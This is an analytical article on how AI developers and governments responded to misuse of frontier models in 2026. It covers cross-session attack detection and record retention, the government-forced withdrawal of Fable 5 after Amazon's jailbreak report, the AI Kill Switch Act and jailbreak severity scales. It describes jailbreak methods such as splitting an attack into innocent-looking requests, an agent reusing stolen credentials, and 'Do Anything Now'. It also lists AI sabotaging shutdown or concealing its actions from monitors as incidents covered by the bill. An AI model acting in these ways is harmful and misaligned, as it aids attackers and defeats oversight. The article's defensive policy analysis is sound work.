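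Bans also leave attackers free to reuse the method. In September 2026, Anthropic reported another operation, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites the operation as an example of an attack that can go undetected when each request is checked on its own.

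### Thirty days of records

Linking requests over days or weeks requires keeping them. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which its systems checked each prompt and answer and then discarded them. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for that model and Mythos 5. It would keep prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

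The system automatically deletes the records after 30 days, unless they have been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the retained business data without explicit permission. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published later in June, described the records as part of the company's defence against jailbreaks. Anthropic didn't expect to block every jailbreak, so it wanted to be able to find the successful ones and stop them quickly.

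Anthropic has argued that detection needs records from a "meaningful period of time", but not that 30 days is exactly the right period. If an attack begins 40 days before anyone notices it, the unflagged requests from the first ten days will have been deleted, and those requests may show how the attackers got past the guardrails.

Investigators can answer some questions with much less data. Klein told CyberScoop that GTG-1002 worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, which was part of the evidence for who was behind it. The times of the requests are enough to show that schedule, but investigators need the text to find out whether someone has split an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

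Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report in which Anthropic predicted the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". In the same report, Anthropic saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI still offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

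Customers in regulated industries generally accepted the security argument but had trouble complying with the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies must also follow strict rules about who may see unpublished financial information, privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Many were willing to have a person review suspicious activity, but only if that person was one of their own employees.

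### Leaving the records with the customer

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Prompts and answers must still be kept for 30 days, but they can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Metz reports that the cloud service periodically runs Anthropic's software to scan the stored data, for about 15 minutes at a time. The software looks, for instance, for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

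When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert includes the kind of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not the prompts or answers. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversations. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

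It is less clear how the customer's team reads the safety records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the system's documentation, reports that they are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Reviewers may have to use the identifiers to find the same conversations in their company's other logs, which would work only if the company keeps them.

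| | Zero retention | 30 days with the provider | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and answers stay | Nowhere, once the checks are complete | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud storage |
| What the automated checks can compare | Little beyond the current request | Requests across time and accounts | Requests within a rolling window |
| Who can review a flagged conversation | Nobody, unless the customer has its own copy | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's security team |

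The new system opened as a public beta on 23 November and was still in beta in December 2026. Eligible customers could use it through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come. On Anthropic's platform, it covered requests sent through the main programming interface, but not automatically uploaded files, batch results or sessions with the agents that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic charges nothing for it, though customers pay for the storage.

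For everyone else, the provider still kept records by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the list of models under the rule, also mentions a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention until they move to the new system. The classifiers still check those customers' requests as they arrive, but there is no stored history to search for an attack spread over many sessions, which is the gap the 30-day rule was meant to close.

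Customer-held records also make some attacks harder to reconstruct. If an attacker steals keys from five companies and does a fifth of the work with each, every company holds only a fifth of the evidence. Anthropic might notice five similar alerts, but it couldn't open the conversations to compare them. It would have to persuade five security teams to investigate, and each would need enough staff to handle its alerts promptly.

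The arrangement also assumes that the customer is honest. It suits a bank whose key has been stolen or whose agent has started breaking into other systems, because the bank would want to know and could act. GTG-1002, however, posed as a security company. If a group like that qualified for customer-held storage, the alerts about its attack would go to the attackers, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to ban them without being able to read what they had asked Claude to do.

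## Withdrawing a whole model: Fable 5 in June 2026

Unlike banning an account, withdrawing a model cuts off all its users at once, including companies that have built products on it. It therefore makes sense mainly when no narrower measure can contain the danger. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, following a report of one way to bypass its guardrails.

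### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and released Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, to selected organisations. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it past its guardrails so that it identified flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

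Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber skills of all the leading developers' models. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) instead reports that Amazon went to the government before it told Anthropic. The order matters because security researchers normally give a product's maker the first chance to fix a flaw.

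At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a single call at 1 p.m., in which the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

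Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but businesses in finance, health care and infrastructure lost a model they were using in their daily operations.

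Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Some access to Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from its licence requirement, namely American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The model with fewer guardrails therefore came back first. This order is reasonable if the danger depends on who uses the model, because the government knew who these organisations were. It also resembles a half-open circuit breaker, but trusted organisations don't attack the model, so restoring their access didn't test whether the bypass still worked.

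### Testing the report on weaker models

Anthropic spent the two weeks after the order reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. The main test was to give other models the same work. An attacker gains nothing new from the bypass if a weaker, publicly available model produces the same answers.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models.

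This comparison is strong evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. Strong and weak models both find easy flaws, so the comparison doesn't test what a strong model would find in harder code, such as the bank software that an attacker who learned the technique would want to target. A more informative experiment would count how many of the flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't are revealed by Fable 5 when someone uses the technique. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the reported examples.

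Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking questions that a defender would normally ask, and called the government's response "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Moussouris is not an entirely neutral reviewer, since Anthropic chose her and she later publicly called for the government to lift the controls. But she had read the report, and few of the people arguing about it had.

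### What the new classifier fixed

According to Anthropic, the bypass reached only into the safety margin. The company still worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, Fable 5 may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. A crude filter that searched for a phrase common to all of Amazon's prompts could score just as well and still miss the next technique. To find out whether the classifier blocks the whole class of attacks, testers would need attacks its developers had never seen, such as the same request reworded or split across several conversations. Anthropic published no result of that kind when Fable 5 returned.

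The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This suggests that it had learned something more general than Amazon's wording, since a filter for one phrase would be unlikely to have that effect. But a classifier can flag more ordinary programming requests without getting any better at recognising a new attack.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the guardrails from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no success rates or description of the attacks they tried. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose Secretary had taken the model off the market. If its researchers did consider the original guardrails that strong, their finding weakens the case for the order as much as it supports the repair.

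Anthropic also did not publish how much false positives increased. By its own account, it made Fable 5 less useful to programmers to block routine defensive work. That may have been an acceptable tradeoff for getting the model back. Whether the change made anyone safer depends on whether the government was right about the danger.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The government published little of its reasoning, so the case for the order comes mostly from officials' remarks to reporters and from what people already knew about the model. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release. Mythos could find flaws that human experts had missed for decades and combine them into complete attacks. Only Fable 5's guardrails kept the public from using those skills, and Amazon had reported a way past them. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in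 Anthropic, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

A successful attack on a power grid or a bank can do irreversible damage, whereas Anthropic could switch the model back on. Waiting for proof would have given anyone who discovered the bypass independently time to use it. One official told Axios that the administration did not see competing models as national-security threats because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access itself.

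The government was worried before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the administration had approved. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. These earlier worries may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, although nobody needed a bypass to get cyber help from that model.

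Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which in Anthropic's view amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that no developer can yet prevent every narrow one. Anthropic had therefore aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer.

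Anthropic was judging the severity of a weakness in its own product while it had a lot of money at stake. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June. Its 12 June statement mentioned a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities but omitted that Fable 5 had produced exploit code in one case, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. The reruns suggest that this code was unremarkable, but a government that had just heard about it from Amazon would have had reason to find the first statement incomplete.

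Both sides accepted that the bypass was real. They disagreed about how much it added to what attackers could already do, and a simple rule for each day of a stop shows why this matters:

continue the stop while: chance per day of an attack that only the bypass makes possible × damage > cost of the stop per day

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an attack would cause $20 billion of damage and the stop costs users and the developer $10 million a day. The stop is then worthwhile if the daily chance of such an attack is above one in 2,000. On the first day, before any independent laboratory has examined the report, a cautious official could reasonably think the chance is that high. If weaker models then turn out to give the same help, most of these attacks no longer depend on the bypass, and the chance of one that does could fall far below one in 2,000. This rule leaves out attacks that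 succeed because defenders have lost the model too. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticised the shutdown for hurting defenders in this way.

By this reasoning, a stop of a day or two was easier to defend than one of 18 days. Anthropic reported on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match the behaviour in the report, and a government laboratory could probably have checked that claim over the weekend. It couldn't have tested every way of extending the technique by then, but the government could have asked Anthropic to lower the classifier's threshold while the tests continued. That would have inconvenienced programmers by sending many more coding requests to Opus 4.8, but they would still have had a capable model, and everybody else would have kept Fable 5.

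SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* reports a much more alarming claim. Senator Mark Warner, citing General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, said Mythos had penetrated nearly all of their classified systems within hours. SC Media calls the claim unverified, and neither agency has publicly confirmed it. Even if true, it concerns the underlying model's skill and wouldn't show that Amazon's technique gave Fable 5's users access to that skill.

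### A trade rule as an off switch

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Lutnick therefore had no AI law to use and relied on export controls, which govern what American companies may sell or send abroad.

The law firm Mayer Brown explains the method in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick's letter cited a power to put interim controls on new technology essential to national security, and a rule about products that foreign military intelligence services might use. That rule names specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from all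 countries. Mayer Brown thinks public knowledge of the models' offensive skills gave the finding of risk some factual basis, and calls its worldwide reach unprecedented.

A bigger legal problem is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export at all. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5's users send prompts and get replies, but never see its source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

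The department could argue that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, but Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because the same rules don't restrict showing a foreigner a compiled program, even though a determined engineer can work out much of its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew it a week later, so the courts may not have to rule on it.

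The choice of law also determined the scope of the stop, which matched the risk poorly. The order applied only to foreigners' access, but an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. The order closed the bypass to everyone only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. With such a check, it could have complied by cutting off only foreigners, which would have left the bypass open to Americans.

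### Who decides, and how service comes back

The four lawmakers who questioned Lutnick on 18 June, two from each party, asked mainly about procedure. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who took part. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or repair Fable 5 before issuing the order, and who could restore access, on what criteria and by when.

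Those questions need answers before a circuit breaker trips. In June nobody outside the administration knew the trip condition, and the condition for restoring service was set through negotiation. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer can meet that condition, and the government eventually accepted a weaker one.

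Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic made four commitments to the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to test the model and its guardrails, and lend them technical staff to help. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes. It will provide people and computing power for joint research. It will work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard for testing and security. Anthropic also promised a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

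The first two commitments address a weakness exposed in June. Amazon's finding reached the Treasury Secretary through a chance remark on a call about another subject, and the company and the government then argued under a deadline about what it meant. With an agreed channel, government testers could start rerunning the tests in a report on the day it arrives. Early access would have helped less, because Amazon found the bypass even though Anthropic says it had tested Fable 5's guardrails with the US government and others for thousands of hours before the launch.

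A developer that alone decides whether to withdraw its model has a conflict of interest, because it loses money every day the model is off. Officials can ignore that loss, but they can misread a technical report or act on a grudge, and this administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is set out in law, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party.

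A sensible arrangement might allow an official to order a stop on incomplete evidence, but only for a few days. Independent testers would try to reproduce the reported bypass in that time, and the stop would end unless the official renewed it and gave reasons. The developer would know from the start which test it had to pass. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, since publishing a working bypass helps attackers, but a judge or a congressional committee could examine it.

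### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu argues that in June the federal government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument", with no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

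The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a model during the year it launches, which was the case for Fable 5 in June. The Secretary could correct this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions every year.

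The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
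- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these plainly covers a user's jailbreak. A lawyer could argue that a model helping a burglar is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but the bill's examples are about systems that disobey or escape supervision. The second kind might apply if a jailbreak led to a disastrous cyberattack, but only after the damage was done. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is how Amazon found its bypass. The June episode is one of Lieu's main arguments for the bill, yet the bill would probably not have authorised an order against Fable 5, and it would not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

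| | The order of June 2026 | The AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trip condition | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Scope | All foreign nationals, in practice everybody | Proportionate to the incident, from one account to the whole system |
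| Explanation | A confidential letter to the company | A report to Congress |
| Ways to challenge it | A licence application or a lawsuit | A petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| When it ends | When the Secretary withdraws it | No time limit or conditions in the bill |

The bill's clearest improvement is the range of possible responses. When it writes the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, so investigators would have evidence. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

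The bill's appeal process is fast but favours the government. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no reply counts as a refusal. Under this timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June, 11 days before the government lifted the controls. A company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The bill also doesn't specify what the company must fix to get its model back.

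Doubts about the bill mostly concern what it would cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would apply to the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The attack began inside an OpenAI test and involved one of the company's unreleased models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, objected to the June order on more basic grounds, which also apply to the bill. He had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, and argued that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack.

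Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the government to intervene earlier. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA a powerful new model for 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Under Lieu's bill, a missed deadline keeps the model switched off. The difference is understandable, since Lieu's bill covers models that have already caused trouble and the American AI Security Act covers models that haven't. But a review before release would still leave the government without a plan for a bypass found afterwards.

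Lieu's bill has some support from both parties. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, backed a kill-switch requirement in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing for a vote before Congress ended on 3 January. Without that vote, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority, where Lieu will be the fourth-ranking member in his party's leadership.

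## Rating a jailbreak to decide how strongly to respond

Anthropic and the US government agreed in June 2026 that researchers had got past Fable 5's guardrails, but they had no common way to rate how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later noted that there is no shared standard for which jailbreaks developers should fix first or when governments should step in.

Treating every jailbreak alike doesn't work. If, as Anthropic argues, developers can't prevent every minor jailbreak, a circuit breaker that withdrew a model after any confirmed jailbreak would keep it offline almost all the time. But a routine classifier update alone would come too late if a jailbreak was helping criminals shut down a bank.

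The number of subjects a jailbreak unlocks is a poor guide to its danger. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. That made it universal, but the first ChatGPT probably provided little information about breaking into computers that an attacker couldn't find elsewhere. A jailbreak that unlocks just one skill of a far stronger model may do more harm.

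Software security has for years had a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in programs from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

### Anthropic's draft of July 2026

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale just after Fable 5 returned. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported that the scale was designed to help companies and governments discuss the risks of a jailbreak. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each one on four axes.

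| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a big time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
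| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help somebody who is already good at breaking into computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. Inaccurate output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

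Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Addition makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

severity = gain × breadth × ease × discoverability

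log severity = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log discoverability

If each point stood for a tripling, for example, one more point on any axis would triple the severity.

Multiplying the scores makes the severity zero whenever the capability gain is zero, but adding them doesn't. If every axis goes up to 4, a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability could still score 12 points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that a capability gain of zero ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0.

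Assessors may also use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced one output that is dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may combine with other unfixed jailbreaks into something much worse.

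The emphasis on capability gain is unusual. An earlier scale from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, mainly measures how widely a jailbreak works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of ten:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it can be adapted to + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In its own example, 0DIN gives a score of 6.95 to a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on all three subjects, but only on the most dangerous of those ten models, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65. That ranking might suit a researcher looking for weaknesses common to the whole industry, but it would not suit a developer deciding whether to withdraw the dangerous model.

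### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. *Explained* (Kumari) describes the framework's aim as a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity guardrails. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports several differences from Anthropic's draft.

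| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Levels from 0 to 4 | Ratings from 0 to 3 |
| Combining the factors | Adds the scores on all four axes | Groups the factors into severity and likelihood |
| Capability gain | Zero ends the scoring; otherwise it is one axis among four | Sets a floor and a ceiling |
| Status | Early draft, open to comment | Open to comment until 21 December, with advice not to rely on it yet |

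Anthropic described its four axes in two pairs, one covering what the attacker gains and the other how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. Keeping severity and likelihood separate is more useful for planning a response than adding all four scores together. The developer may have time to build a careful fix for a jailbreak that is severe but unlikely to spread. If the jailbreak is already public, the developer needs a quick response, even if that means blocking more harmless requests for a while.

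The floor and ceiling address a weakness in adding the scores. Suppose every axis in Anthropic's draft goes up to 4. Jailbreak A gives attackers only slightly more than they already have, but it is broad, easy to use and public, so it scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. Jailbreak B produces expert-level attacks on one kind of system, but it takes great skill to use and only a trusted reporter knows about it, so it scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6.

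B looks more dangerous if the system it works on runs a power grid, but A has more than twice as many points. Under Anthropic's rules, assessors could use their judgement to raise B but couldn't lower A. A ceiling set by capability gain would keep A from rising far however popular it becomes, and a floor would keep B from dropping too low just because it is difficult. The floor also helps address the argument in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk subjects are still dangerous.

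### Why the same behaviour can get a different rating

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could type specially crafted text into a website's search box, for example, and run commands on the server when the program logged the text. The security company Rapid7 reports that Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a fix on 10 December 2021, and that the flaw has a CVSS severity score of 10, the highest possible.

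Anthropic's example has three scenarios in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something very valuable and gets a higher level. The third is set today, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

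The model does the same thing each time, but attackers now have different tools. The CVSS score is still 10 because it rates the flaw in Log4j, while the CJS level rates what an attacker gains by jailbreaking the model.

A rating of CJS-0 therefore doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA still counts it among the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities, and finding and fixing every affected copy may take years. A criminal who finds an unpatched server can use the flaw without a jailbroken model.

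The zero also applies only to finding the flaw. If a jailbreak got an AI agent to search for thousands of unpatched servers and break into them without supervision, the attacker might work much faster, even though the flaw is years old. An assessor has to compare the whole task with what existing tools can do.

### Scoring the Amazon report

The CJS scale did not exist when Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's guardrails in June, but enough evidence has since come out to attempt a score. The scores below are judgements, taking 4 as the top of each axis. The last three scores matter only if the capability gain is above zero.

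| Axis | Published evidence | Score | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Three less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the same exploit code | 0 | That the examples in the report are typical of what the technique can do |
| Breadth | Fable 5 found several flaws | 1 or 2 | How different the flaws were from one another |
| Ease of weaponization | An outside expert said the researchers asked questions a defender would normally ask, but only one flaw led to exploit code | 2 or 3 | How much more work a real attack would take |
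| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but had found it within days of the launch | 0 to 4 | Whether secrecy matters more than how easy it is to rediscover |

On the published evidence, the result is CJS-0, although Anthropic didn't publish a score of its own.

The zero is less certain for the technique as a whole, because the published comparison covers only the reported examples. If the technique also helped Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss, the capability gain would be at least 1, the other axes would count, and the total would be between 4 and 10.

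Discoverability accounts for four of the six points in that range, because two parts of Anthropic's definition conflict here. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, but one so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the full score. If Amazon's researchers did use a defender's ordinary questions, the higher score seems more sensible, because other people could come up with the same questions even if Amazon kept them confidential.

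None of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level clearly applies. The exploit code was unremarkable, and Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique in about two weeks. There is no public evidence that anyone combined it with another jailbreak. On this reading, an 18-day worldwide shutdown followed a jailbreak at the lowest level of the scale.

The scale wouldn't have settled the argument on 12 June, because the comparison with other models was incomplete and the capability gain was still uncertain. But with it, both sides would have known which test to run first. If weaker models could do the same work, there was little reason to spend the weekend debating how easy the technique was to use. Until such a test is done, recording the capability gain as unknown and acting on the highest plausible score would be safer than entering a zero.

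### What can go wrong with a rating

The tools available to attackers can improve quickly. In November 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, to find a critical flaw in Java in about an hour. They needed two more hours to build an exploit, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could hijack corporate servers through critical Java flaw affecting Jira*. If ordinary Codex users can do the same, a jailbreak that lets Fable 5 find flaws of this difficulty gives attackers much less than it would have before Codex could find them.

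Even then, a jailbreak that revealed this flaw before anyone else knew of it would have needed an urgent response. Under Anthropic's rule about dangerous outputs, an assessor could raise the level because of what the model found. The urgent step would be to warn Oracle, which maintains the affected Java software, because retraining Fable 5's classifier would not protect companies already running that software.

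Weak guardrails on a competitor's model can also lower a jailbreak's rating. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research group FAR.AI reports that it ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and a jailbreak works on each. Attackers who can already use one model gain little from the other, so each company could rate the capability gain from its own jailbreak as zero. Neither would then have a reason to fix its own jailbreak, although attackers would lose a great deal if both did.

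One solution is to compare what a jailbroken model does with what other models do when their guardrails work. Another is to rate a jailbreak that affects several companies once, as if all the affected models were a single product. The Forum is well placed to coordinate this because competing developers are members. In either case, ratings need regular review and may need to rise or fall. A jailbreak that adds nothing today could become valuable again if a competitor repairs its guardrails.

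Several minor jailbreaks can also add up to a serious one. Conventional software has the same problem. SC Media's *Stop patching by score* describes two flaws in Cisco equipment. The first let an outsider create a local account with high privileges, and the second let the holder of that account take full control of the machine. The second flaw's CVSS score of 7.2 was accurate, according to the article, but it didn't reflect the flaw's role in completing the takeover.

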